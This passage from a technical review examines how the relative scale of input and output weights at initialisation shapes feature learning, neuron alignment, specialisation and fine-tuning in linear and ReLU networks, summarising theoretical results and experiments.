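| Downstream | ±0.001 | 10 | 4.2 | none | 1.1 | below 0.001 |

From the upstream start, the neuron with the positive output weight turns towards the first input and switches off for the second, and the other neuron does the reverse. The kernel entry linking the two inputs changes from −100 to 0, although the weights move by only about 1% of their initial length. In a linear network with the same initial weights, that entry would stay at −100.

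Much of the upstream network's speed comes from its large output weights, which act like a higher learning rate. However, the downstream network is the slowest of the three, even though its weights are just as large in total. Its two neurons start with the same direction, so unless they turn, they can only produce equal outputs for the two inputs. Each has to turn by about 4° before the network can fit the targets. Another pair of neurons pointing along the first input would remove the need to turn, because the output weights could then fit both examples.

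ReLU networks with downstream starts remain lazy in the sense that their initial features are sufficient when enough neurons point in different directions. This agrees with the infinite-width phase diagram, in which strongly downstream networks are lazy at any overall scale.

### Early alignment from small balanced starts

The idea that ReLU neurons change direction before they fit the data is older than the theory of unbalanced starts. Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly (2018), in *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features*, studied two-layer ReLU networks in the limit of tiny initial weights and tiny gradient steps. They trained a network with 200 hidden neurons on five points on a line, with target values 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. The network usually joined the points with straight lines when its initial weights were small, and fitted them with an irregular curve when the weights were larger.

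Their explanation divides the possible directions of $w$ into sectors, one for each activation pattern. While the weights are tiny, all neurons in a sector receive the same constant signal $D$. Neurons with positive output weights turn towards $D$, and those with negative output weights turn away from it. If a neuron crosses into another sector, its signal changes. Each neuron eventually either settles where its sector's signal points along its own direction, or switches off for every input and stops learning.

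In the two-input example, a neuron that is on for both inputs receives the signal $x_1-x_2$, which points out of its sector. Once it crosses the boundary, it is on for $x_1$ only, so it receives the signal $x_1$ and settles in that sector. The number of sectors depends only on the data, so there are finitely many final directions, however wide the network is. Maennel and colleagues proved that, as the initial weights shrink, the trained network almost always approaches one of finitely many functions. For training inputs on a line, these functions are piecewise linear with a limited number of kinks.

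Their proof assumes that $|a|=\|w\|$ for every neuron, so δ = 0. They note that this assumption is for convenience, since δ vanishes anyway when all the weights shrink together. The equations of Kunin and colleagues include this case and also allow δ to stay fixed while the neuron's size shrinks. While the network's output is negligible and a neuron's output weight keeps its sign, δ affects only how fast the neuron turns. An upstream neuron therefore follows the same path as a balanced one and reaches the same direction sooner. A downstream neuron follows this path so slowly that the network may fit the data before the neuron has turned much.

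Later studies of small initial weights analyse particular kinds of data, such as orthogonal or linearly separable inputs, and Kunin and colleagues note that the ones they reviewed all assume balanced or nearly balanced weights. Alignment also occurs with finite steps. *When Both Layers Learn* (2026) proves this for gradient descent on a linear target, where one ReLU neuron aligns with the target direction and another with its opposite. How many steps this takes depends on the step size and the length of the target vector. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (2026) tested SGD on one example at a time, training both layers on 20-dimensional inputs. Alignment came before fitting in all 20 runs at each width of 4, 16 and 64 hidden neurons.

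Faster alignment from an upstream start is not always an advantage, because early alignment can remove directions that the network needs later. Maennel and colleagues give an example in which all the targets are positive and the inputs lie inside the unit ball, with a constant added as an extra input. Neurons then have only one final direction, and in the limit of vanishing weights the network can do no more than a single neuron. With small but finite weights, some neurons still point elsewhere when the loss starts to fall, and these can fit what a single neuron cannot. *Early alignment in two-layer networks training is a two-edged sword* (2024) describes a two-dimensional case where the network stays close to a single ReLU neuron throughout a later phase of training.

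### Which neuron learns a feature

Random initialisation gives each neuron its own δ. Kunin and colleagues left the effect of this spread to future work, and later theory suggests that the spread can determine which neurons learn a feature and which become redundant.

Jarvis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation*, call a network specialised when one neuron accounts for a feature and the others stay inactive. They first studied a linear network with two hidden neurons and one output, trained on whitened inputs. Both neurons learn the same target, and whatever one learns reduces the error left for the other. Assuming that both neurons point along the target from early in training, their strengths $\omega_1$ and $\omega_2$ follow

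$$\dot\omega_j=\sqrt{\lambda_j^2+4\omega_j^2}\;(s-\omega_1-\omega_2),$$

where $s$ is the target strength and $\lambda_j$ is the neuron's gap. Jarvis and colleagues considered only neurons with larger output weights than input weights. They found that the network specialises when one neuron finishes learning before the other has begun, which requires a large difference between the two gaps. For example, if both strengths start at 0.01 and the target is 1, the final strengths are:

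| Gaps | Final strengths |
|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| 10 and 0 | 0.99 and 0.01 |
| 10 and 5 | 0.66 and 0.34 |
| 10 and 10 | 0.50 and 0.50 |

How imbalanced the two neurons are relative to each other therefore matters more than whether they are imbalanced at all. Specialisation is also different from rich training. The winning neuron in the second row is strongly upstream, and in a linear network such a neuron has an almost constant kernel.

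Jarvis and colleagues then studied nonlinear networks with two hidden neurons learning from a teacher with one. Earlier work had suggested that sigmoidal networks specialise and ReLU networks do not, but Jarvis and colleagues found initial weights that reversed this. With both activation functions, the inequality between the two output weights at the start had the strongest influence on specialisation. They also tested a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images into a few numbers and reconstructs them. They multiplied the Xavier weights in the encoder's first block of layers by a gain $g$ and those in its output layer by $1/g$. Smaller values of $g$ gave more clearly separated factors at a similar reconstruction error. This is only weak evidence for the effect of balance, because shrinking a block of several layers and enlarging a single one also changes the overall scale,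 and because the experiment used Adam, which does not conserve the gaps.

Wang (2026), in *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (the "gauge" is the rescaling symmetry), proved a sharper result for a single ReLU neuron learning from a one-neuron teacher, with unlimited, normally distributed inputs. If the student neuron has a positive initial size, it eventually learns the teacher's direction whatever its δ, unless it starts in exactly the opposite direction. For large positive $D$, the time to align is proportional to $1/D$ when δ is $D$ and to $D$ when δ is $-D$, so doubling $D$ quadruples the ratio between the two times.

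With several neurons, the slow ones may never align. Wang started $m$ neurons in the same direction, at most 60° from the teacher's, each with size $1/m$. If all of them have the same δ, they stay identical and each ends with $1/m$ of the feature. If one has δ = $D$ and the others have δ = $-D$, with $D$ large enough for the number of neurons, the upstream neuron learns the whole feature and the sizes of the others go to zero. The two networks compute the same function as each other both before and after training.

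The upstream neuron keeps its advantage because it removes the error that would have turned the others. It comes close to the teacher in a time proportional to $1/D$, after which the loss falls exponentially at a rate proportional to $D$. The error then disappears so quickly that the downstream neurons turn by only about $1/D^2$ more in total. Since they still point away from the teacher, any contribution from them would add to the error, so their output weights shrink to zero. Their input weights stay large, with a length approaching $\sqrt D$.

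In a simulation with eight neurons and $D=32$, the upstream neuron started with an output weight of about 5.7 and input weights of length 0.02, and the other seven started with these values swapped. The upstream neuron learned the feature as predicted. Wang also proved the result for gradient descent with small enough steps.

Another experiment used two teacher neurons and eight students with different initial directions in ten dimensions. Moving the positive gaps from one pair of students to another changed which students learned the two features, in all 20 random seeds at every imbalance tested. The initial directions still matter, because other students sometimes kept part of the second feature when both upstream students started nearer the same teacher.

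The effect depends entirely on how the optimiser treats rescaled weights. Wang notes that an update rule exactly respecting the rescaling symmetry would give the same sequence of functions however the scale is split between input and output weights.

### How the strength of features falls off

Imbalance also affects how strongly a layer represents different parts of a task. *Learning Reshapes Power-Law Anisotropy in Internal Representations* (Nakamuta and Teramae, 2026) solves this exactly for a very wide two-layer linear network with equal numbers of inputs and outputs. The variance of the $k$-th input direction falls off as $k^{-\alpha}$, and the squared strength of the teacher's response to that direction falls off as $k^{-\beta}$. The variance of the hidden representation along each direction can follow up to four power laws.

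| Stage or regime | Exponent | Fall in variance from $k$ to $10k$, if α = β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights dominate | $\alpha$ | 10-fold |
| Early learning | $3\alpha+\beta$ | 10,000-fold |
| Learned, mainly in the first layer | $\alpha+\beta$ | 100-fold |
| Learned, in both layers | $\alpha+\beta/2$ | 32-fold |

The early spectrum is steep because strong input directions also learn faster. The input weights for direction $k$ initially grow in proportion to $k^{-\alpha}k^{-\beta/2}$, and the variance contains the square of this factor multiplied by the input's variance.

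The last two rows differ because of the balance between output and input weights. Much larger output weights make the input weights exaggerate the contrasts in the task, which makes the spectrum steeper. The third row therefore requires the output weights to start much larger than the input weights. Nakamuta and Teramae count this as feature learning, although it resembles the semi-structured lazy regime, which is lazy by the kernel measure.

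In a simulated nonlinear network, the exponent changed from α to $\alpha+\beta$ over a limited range of directions in the rich regime and stayed at α in the lazy regime. This agrees with the theory, but the theory assumes unlimited data and a teacher whose directions match those of the inputs.

### Limits in deeper networks

No comparable theory exists for deep ReLU networks. When a neuron in one layer switches off, the inputs to all later layers change, and these networks lack the extra symmetries that simplify deep linear networks. Kunin and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work and suggest analysing each path through the network separately. *Compressive Sensing* (2026), a survey, describes the extension of early alignment beyond two layers as "widely open".

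Wang proved that in a ReLU network of any depth without normalisation layers, dividing a hidden neuron's input weights by ρ and multiplying its output weights by ρ makes the input weights turn ρ² times faster and the output weights ρ² times more slowly. The result covers the speeds at a single point in training, not where training ends.

In a two-layer network with one output, slowing the output weights has no drawback, because each neuron has a single output weight, which has no direction to learn. In a deeper network, the output weights of one hidden layer are the input weights of the next. Enlarging them makes the earlier layer learn its directions faster but makes the enlarged weights change direction more slowly. An upstream start in one layer can therefore be a downstream start in the next, and the two-layer theory does not determine which effect matters more.

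## Experiments that vary the balance

In experiments on nonlinear networks, starting the first layer's weights small relative to the later layers' tends to increase feature learning, which mostly agrees with the two-layer ReLU theory. On some tasks it also lowers the test error or the number of examples a network needs. Relative scale seems to matter less when all the weights start large. Most of the experiments change the speed of learning along with the balance, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

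### A sweep over overall and relative scale

Kunin and colleagues extended the teacher–student experiment of Chizat and colleagues, in which a student network with 50 hidden ReLU neurons learns from 1,000 examples with 100-dimensional inputs, labelled by a teacher with three neurons. The student's neurons came in cancelling pairs, so its output started at zero. Kunin and colleagues varied the overall scale τ from 0.1 to 2 and the gap δ from −1 to 1, and repeated the grid with 16 random seeds. Runs with the same seed had the same teacher, data and starting directions, and differed only in the lengths of the neurons' weights and in the learning rate, which was $0.005/\tau^2$.

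A smaller version of the experiment, with two-dimensional inputs and 20 examples, shows the effect of relative scale. Four student networks started from the same directions and trained for a million steps.

| Start | Size of output weights | Length of input weights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 0.1, δ = 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | rich |
| τ = 2, δ = 0 | 2 | 2 | lazy |
| τ = 0.1, δ = 1 | 1 | 0.01 | neurons line up closely with the teacher's |
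| τ = 0.1, δ = −1 | 0.01 | 1 | no alignment |

In the 100-dimensional sweep, the lowest test loss came from a small τ and a large positive δ. The kernel distance and the text both show that these networks learned richly, although the figure's caption labels them lazy. Many of their activation patterns flipped while their weights moved very little, as the theory predicts for short input weight vectors.

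Downstream networks with a small τ had to move their weights much further to fit the data, partly because the neurons are paired. The 50 neurons start with only 25 distinct directions, and reweighting 25 features cannot in general fit 1,000 examples, so the long input vectors eventually have to turn. This behaviour is called the delayed rich regime.

The upstream networks also learned faster at the start. At τ = 0.1, a typical diagonal entry of the initial NTK is about 100 times larger for δ = 1 than for δ = 0 or δ = −1, because training the input weights can move the output in 100 directions and training the output weight can move it in only one. Kunin and colleagues therefore trained the networks ten times longer. Between 100,000 and a million steps, the training loss kept falling but the test loss and the distance measures hardly changed, so the faster start is unlikely to account for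 the upstream networks' lower test loss.

The sweep is less informative at large overall scales, because the same range of δ covers much less relative imbalance there. At τ = 0.1 and δ = 1, a neuron's squared output weight is about 10,000 times its squared input norm. At τ = 2 and δ = 1, the squared output weight is 4.5 and the squared input norm is 3.5. The grid contains no strongly upstream network with a large overall scale, so it cannot show whether such a network would learn features.

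Kunin and colleagues also trained a network on a task resembling XOR, which no linear function can solve, and mapped the regions of input space in which different sets of neurons are active. From balanced and upstream starts, these regions shifted quickly while the output was still close to zero, and the network fitted the data afterwards. From a lazy start, the regions did not move and the network fitted the data by reweighting its neurons.

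### A second sweep, and a penalty that sets the balance

Demirel, Dominé and colleagues (2026), in *λ-JEPA*, repeated the teacher–student sweep and compared the NTK after 20,000 steps with its initial state. Changing the relative scale alone gave kernel distances between 0.16 and 0.58 at small overall scales, but had little effect at large ones. They concluded that relative scale mainly adjusts the degree of feature learning in a network that is already rich. The experiment supports this for the initialisations they tested. However, they also measured imbalance by the gap itself, and a given gap means less lopsided weights as the overall scale grows.

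They also measured the effective rank of the hidden features, roughly the number of independent directions the features use. At small overall scales, downstream networks ended with a higher rank than balanced or upstream ones. All the downstream runs began at 0.467 of the maximum rank, and their rank rose steadily during training. Paired neurons start with identical features, which caps the initial fraction at 0.5. The result fits the theory, since neurons that turn quickly towards a few useful directions leave the other directions unused.

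A low rank suits a single task with a small teacher, but it can hurt a network whose features will serve many later tasks. The extreme case, in which the features use only a few directions or none, is called collapse. In a linear network, a downstream balance rules it out. If $W_2^\top W_2-W_1W_1^\top=\lambda I$ with λ negative, then

$$W_1W_1^\top=W_2^\top W_2+|\lambda|\,I,$$

so every singular value of the input weights is at least $\sqrt{|\lambda|}$. For λ = −2, none can fall below 1.41.

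Demirel and colleagues turned this into a penalty that sets the balance during training. Ordinary weight decay of strength γ shrinks the balance matrix Δ towards zero. They added the term $-\frac{\rho}{2}\log\det(W_1W_1^\top)$, which becomes very large when any singular value of $W_1$ approaches zero. Its gradient adds $\rho\,(W_1W_1^\top)^{-1}W_1$ to the motion of $W_1$, and therefore $2\rho I$ to the rate of change of $W_1W_1^\top$. The balance matrix then follows

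$$\dot\Delta=-2\gamma\,\Delta-2\rho\,I,$$

and settles at $-(\rho/\gamma)\,I$ whatever the data and the start. In a test with eight inputs, eight hidden neurons and eight outputs, γ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.2 should give a balance of −2. Starting from independent random weights, the eigenvalues of Δ ended between −2.005 and −1.984.

Nonlinear networks do not conserve the full balance matrix, so for these networks Demirel and colleagues applied a similar penalty directly to the covariance of the features. In the ReLU teacher–student network, a stronger penalty raised the rank and the kernel distance and extended feature learning to larger overall scales. They then used the penalty to train vision transformers without labels. After 100 passes through ImageNet, a linear classifier on the frozen features of the larger model reached 74.2% accuracy, compared with 69.7% for LeJEPA and 70.3% for VISReg, the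 two most closely related methods. These results support penalising collapsed features, but they are not evidence about relative scale, because the penalty acts on the features and does not constrain the balance of the weights.

### Four tests in deeper networks

Kunin and colleagues tested upstream starts in four deeper networks by dividing the first layer's initial weights by a factor α. The standard start has α = 1, and a larger α makes the network more upstream.

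| What they measured | Network and task | What α rescales | Range of α and number of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in activations and kernel | LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, on MNIST | first layer ÷ α, last layer × α | 8 runs per setting |
| Smoothness of image filters | small ResNet on CIFAR-10 | convolutional filters ÷ α | not stated |
| Number of examples needed | three hidden layers of 64 neurons, on synthetic hierarchical data | first layer ÷ α, last layer × α | 0.03 to 10, 6 seeds |
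| Time to late generalisation | one-layer transformer on modular arithmetic | token and position embeddings ÷ α | 0.1 to 10, 5 seeds |

In a ReLU network without bias terms, dividing the first layer by α and multiplying the last by α leaves the initial function unchanged. As in a two-layer network, this rescaling is equivalent under gradient descent to multiplying the first layer's learning rate by α² and dividing the last layer's by α², with the rates of the layers in between unchanged. With α = 10, the first layer's rate is 100 times higher and the last layer's is 100 times lower. These tests therefore cannot distinguish balance from a faster first layer, because the two are equivalent in this setting.

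Upstream rescaling is defined relative to the standard initialisation, which need not be balanced. Kunin and colleagues initialised LeNet-5 with the He rule. In its usual form, this network ends with layers of 120 and 84 neurons and ten outputs. Under the forward version of the rule, a neuron in the last hidden layer has a squared input norm of about 2 and a squared output norm of about 0.24. An α of about 2.9 would make the two norms equal, so moderate upstream rescaling brings this layer closer to balance.

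#### Activations and kernels

The NTK of a network with standard initialisation is known to change a great deal early in training. Kunin and colleagues trained LeNet-5 for 500 passes through MNIST and found that this change coincided with flips in the activation patterns rather than with large weight changes. Changing α could strengthen or weaken the effect. This result extends the two-layer mechanism to a deeper network, but it is evidence only about the strength of feature learning.

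#### Edge detectors

The first-layer filters of image networks often turn into edge detectors. To see this more clearly, Kunin and colleagues enlarged the filters of a ResNet from 3 × 3 to 15 × 15 pixels and switched off weight decay. They scored each trained filter by scaling it to length 1 and applying a Laplacian, which responds to abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. Filters that started small ended up much smoother. (The caption attaches this result to α < 1, but since the weights are divided by α, a small start means α > 1.)

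All the networks reached similar training and test accuracy, so the smoother filters brought no visible gain. Smoothness is also an imperfect sign of better learning. A trained filter is the sum of its random initial values and the changes made during training, so smaller initial values leave less noise in the filter and would make it look smoother even if the changes were the same.

#### Hierarchical data

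The Random Hierarchy Model of Petrini and colleagues produces classification tasks with a known structure. Each class can be written as any of several equivalent pairs of high-level symbols, such as *ab* or *ca*. Each symbol can in turn be written as any of several pairs of lower-level symbols, and so on down to the input. A network that learns the rules level by level needs far fewer examples than one that memorises sequences. Kunin and colleagues used eight classes, three levels, eight symbols per level and four equivalent pairs for each class or symbol, so 96 rules generate 131,072 possible inputs, each a sequence of eight symbols.

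They trained on varying fractions of these inputs, using SGD with momentum for 250 passes, and tested on 20,000 examples. Upstream starts reduced the number of examples needed to reach a given accuracy, and downstream starts increased it. This is the strongest evidence among the four tests that an upstream start helps generalisation, because the initial function was the same for every α and the outcome was accuracy on new data. But the task's structure gives a large advantage to networks that learn features.

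#### Grokking

Networks trained on modular arithmetic, such as adding numbers on a clock face, often memorise the training examples first and generalise suddenly, much later. One explanation for this behaviour, called grokking, is that the network moves from lazy to rich training. Kunin and colleagues divided a transformer's embeddings, the weights that turn each token and position into a vector, by α. These make up less than 6% of its weights. Separately, as a control on overall scale, they multiplied the output by a factor τ between 0.5 and 1.5 and divided the learning rate by τ². They recorded the number of steps needed to reach 99% accuracy on the held-out examples, up to a limit of 30,000.

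Smaller embeddings made grokking happen much sooner, and the fastest runs combined an upstream start with a value of τ in the rich range. Varying α and τ on a grid is a better design than changing one scale alone. But dividing the embeddings without enlarging another layer can still change the overall scale, unless normalisation layers cancel the change. Kunin and colleagues also do not name the optimiser, which matters because Adam does not conserve the gaps that define an upstream start.

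### Does a balanced start help with later tasks?

Networks are often trained on a large general dataset (pretraining) before a smaller, more specific one (fine-tuning). Two studies examined which starting balance best prepares a network for later tasks, and a balanced start was not generally the best in either.

#### Transfer in linear networks

Dominé and colleagues first trained linear networks on the hierarchy of living things. They then added a new feature to the dataset, trained only the weights for that feature on one item, and tested the network's predictions for the other items. A strongly downstream network did not generalise to them at all. A network with λ = 0 transferred the hierarchy to the new feature, and the error on the untrained items fell further as λ increased above zero.

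A small example shows why. Suppose four items form two pairs, and each item has its own input. The task has strength 3 for what all four items share, 2 for the difference between the pairs, and 1 for each difference within a pair. The new feature's output weights start at zero, and training sets the feature to 1 for the first item. The network's prediction for any other item is then the inner product of that item's hidden vector with the first item's, divided by the squared length of the first item's hidden vector.

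| Start | Prediction for the other item in the pair | Prediction for items in the other pair |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly downstream | 0 | 0 |
| λ = 0 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Strongly upstream | 0.73 | 0.33 |

In the downstream network, the input weights are nearly the same in every channel, so the four items have unrelated hidden vectors. In the upstream network, the input weights exaggerate the difference between strong and weak channels, and the broad categories dominate the similarity between items. This similarity structure helps when the new feature follows the hierarchy, but if the feature belonged to the first item alone, the upstream network would make the largest errors.

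The upstream network is lazy by the kernel measure, so a lazily trained network can transfer better than a rich one. Transfer here depends on the structure of the layer that the new task reuses.

#### Fine-tuning in linear networks

Dominé and colleagues also pretrained linear networks, changed their balance, and then trained them on new data. Fine-tuning consistently converged faster and gave better results as they raised λ, and did worst near λ = 0. Speed probably accounts for some of this, because strongly unbalanced linear networks learn faster anyway. A higher learning rate might give the balanced network part of the benefit.

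Dominé and colleagues point out that LoRA, a common way of fine-tuning large models, also trains a product of two matrices. LoRA normally starts the output matrix at zero and the input matrix at random values, which makes its initialisation downstream. They left the effect of initialisation on fine-tuning in practice to future work.

#### A theory with sparse tasks

*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* analyses diagonal linear networks, in which each input has its own hidden weight and output weight. Only some inputs matter for each task. Fine-tuning starts with the pretrained hidden weights but resets the output weights to a small fixed value, much as engineers replace the last layer of a pretrained network.

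Suppose an input starts with hidden weight $w_0$ and output weight $v_0$, and pretraining gives it a total weight $\beta$. With $c=w_0^2+v_0^2$ and the output weights reset to zero, its squared hidden weight at the start of fine-tuning is

$$K=2w_0^2\left(1+\sqrt{1+\beta^2/c^2}\right).$$

Fine-tuning selects the solution with the smallest total penalty, and $K$ determines the penalty on each input. When a new weight $b$ is much smaller than $K$, its penalty is roughly $b^2/K$, up to a constant, so a large $K$ lets the network use the input with little penalty. When $b$ is much larger than $K$, the penalty grows almost in proportion to $b$, which favours solutions that use few inputs.

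The table applies this to $c=0.001$. Pretraining has given a weight of 3.16 to the inputs it used and zero to the rest, and fine-tuning considers a weight of 3.16 on one input. The exponent shows how fast the penalty grows with the weight: 2 means like its square, and 1 in proportion to it. (The theory defines relative scale with the opposite sign, so its negative values are upstream.)

| Start | $K$ for a used input | Exponent of its penalty | Cost of an unused input relative to a used one |
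|---|---|---|---|
| Downstream, $w_0=14v_0$ | 6.3 | 1.96 | 26 |
| Balanced | 3.2 | 1.89 | 15 |
| Upstream, $v_0=14w_0$ | 0.032 | 1.23 | 2.7 |

The downstream and balanced networks are strongly biased towards the pretraining inputs, but among those inputs they are only weakly biased towards sparse solutions. The upstream network is clearly biased towards sparse solutions and only mildly towards the pretraining inputs. The theory proves that no setting of the initial weights can give a network both biases at full strength.

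Which start generalises best therefore depends on the second task. An upstream start does worse if that task needs all the inputs that pretraining used, but better if it needs only a tenth of them. When pretraining had too little data to find the right weights, an upstream start can help even if the two tasks use the same inputs, because it leaves the network freer to correct those weights. Simulations matched these predictions. A very large overall scale, or a large reset value for the output weights, removes the influence of pretraining altogether.

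The upstream initialisation works here through its effect on overall scale. Most of the learning in pretraining happened in the output weights, so the hidden weights remain small. Resetting the output weights then leaves all the weights small, and fine-tuning starts in the rich regime. Dominé and colleagues kept the large output weights of their upstream networks, which then fine-tuned in the lazy regime, so the advantage they found has a different cause.

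#### Fine-tuning a ResNet

In the same work, the researchers pretrained a ResNet-18 on 98 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, and fine-tuned it to tell apart the remaining two. They repeated this for 50 random choices of classes. They multiplied the initial weights of the first layer and the first three of the network's four stages by κ. Values of κ below 1, which make the network upstream, improved accuracy after fine-tuning. Values of κ did not always rank consistently, but those differences were not statistically significant.

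In separate runs, multiplying all the initial weights by a larger factor made fine-tuning worse, and shrinking the last layer after pretraining helped at intermediate numbers of examples. The text and the caption differ on which panel shows κ and which shows overall scale, but smaller values did better in both panels. All these interventions left the last layer with fewer active dimensions after fine-tuning, most of which it had already used. The theory predicts this for a network that both reuses and refines its features.

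The κ test does not isolate balance, because shrinking most of the network without enlarging the rest also lowers the overall scale, which helped by itself in the separate runs. ResNet-18 also uses batch normalisation, so shrinking its weights mainly makes them learn faster relative to their size. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* lists normalisation, residual connections and the lack of control over task overlap among the limits of the comparison. It reports that the same initialisation parameters affected generalisation on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and in transformers trained on modular addition.

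### More feature learning, better generalisation?

Several of these experiments report a change in the kernel or the activations as their main result. Göring and colleagues give reasons not to treat such changes as a sign of better generalisation. Besides the NTK, they tested two other measures of feature learning. One of these, the number of last-hidden-layer features that the network's output relies on, was similar for true and shuffled labels, both for a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and for fully connected networks on staircase functions.

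The other measures how much of a hidden layer each feature has to itself. Networks trained on 20,000 staircase examples ended with a test loss of $2\times10^{-7}$ with true labels and 6.4 with shuffled ones. But in the last hidden layer, only the shuffled network showed the pattern associated with strong feature learning, in which a few features have their own dimensions and the rest have close to none. In the first layer, only the network trained on true labels showed this pattern.

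Göring and colleagues varied the scale of the output, not the balance between layers, so their experiments do not directly test upstream starts. Their objection applies to the LeNet-5 result, which consists only of kernel and activation changes. The ResNet is an example, since its filters became smoother but its accuracy did not change. The objection is weaker against the teacher–student sweep and the hierarchical data, where Kunin and colleagues found that upstream starts gave better performance on new data. Both tasks, however, have a small hidden structure that favours feature learning.

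Göring and colleagues propose measuring a network's advantage over kernel regression with its own NTK. This measure would need some care when comparing balances. An upstream network's initial NTK comes almost entirely from the input weights, while a downstream network's comes largely from the output weights. These kernels favour different functions, so two networks with the same initial output can differ in test error even if neither learns any features. Reporting the errors of both the initial kernel and the trained network at each δ in a sweep could separate the effect of the kernel from that of feature learning.
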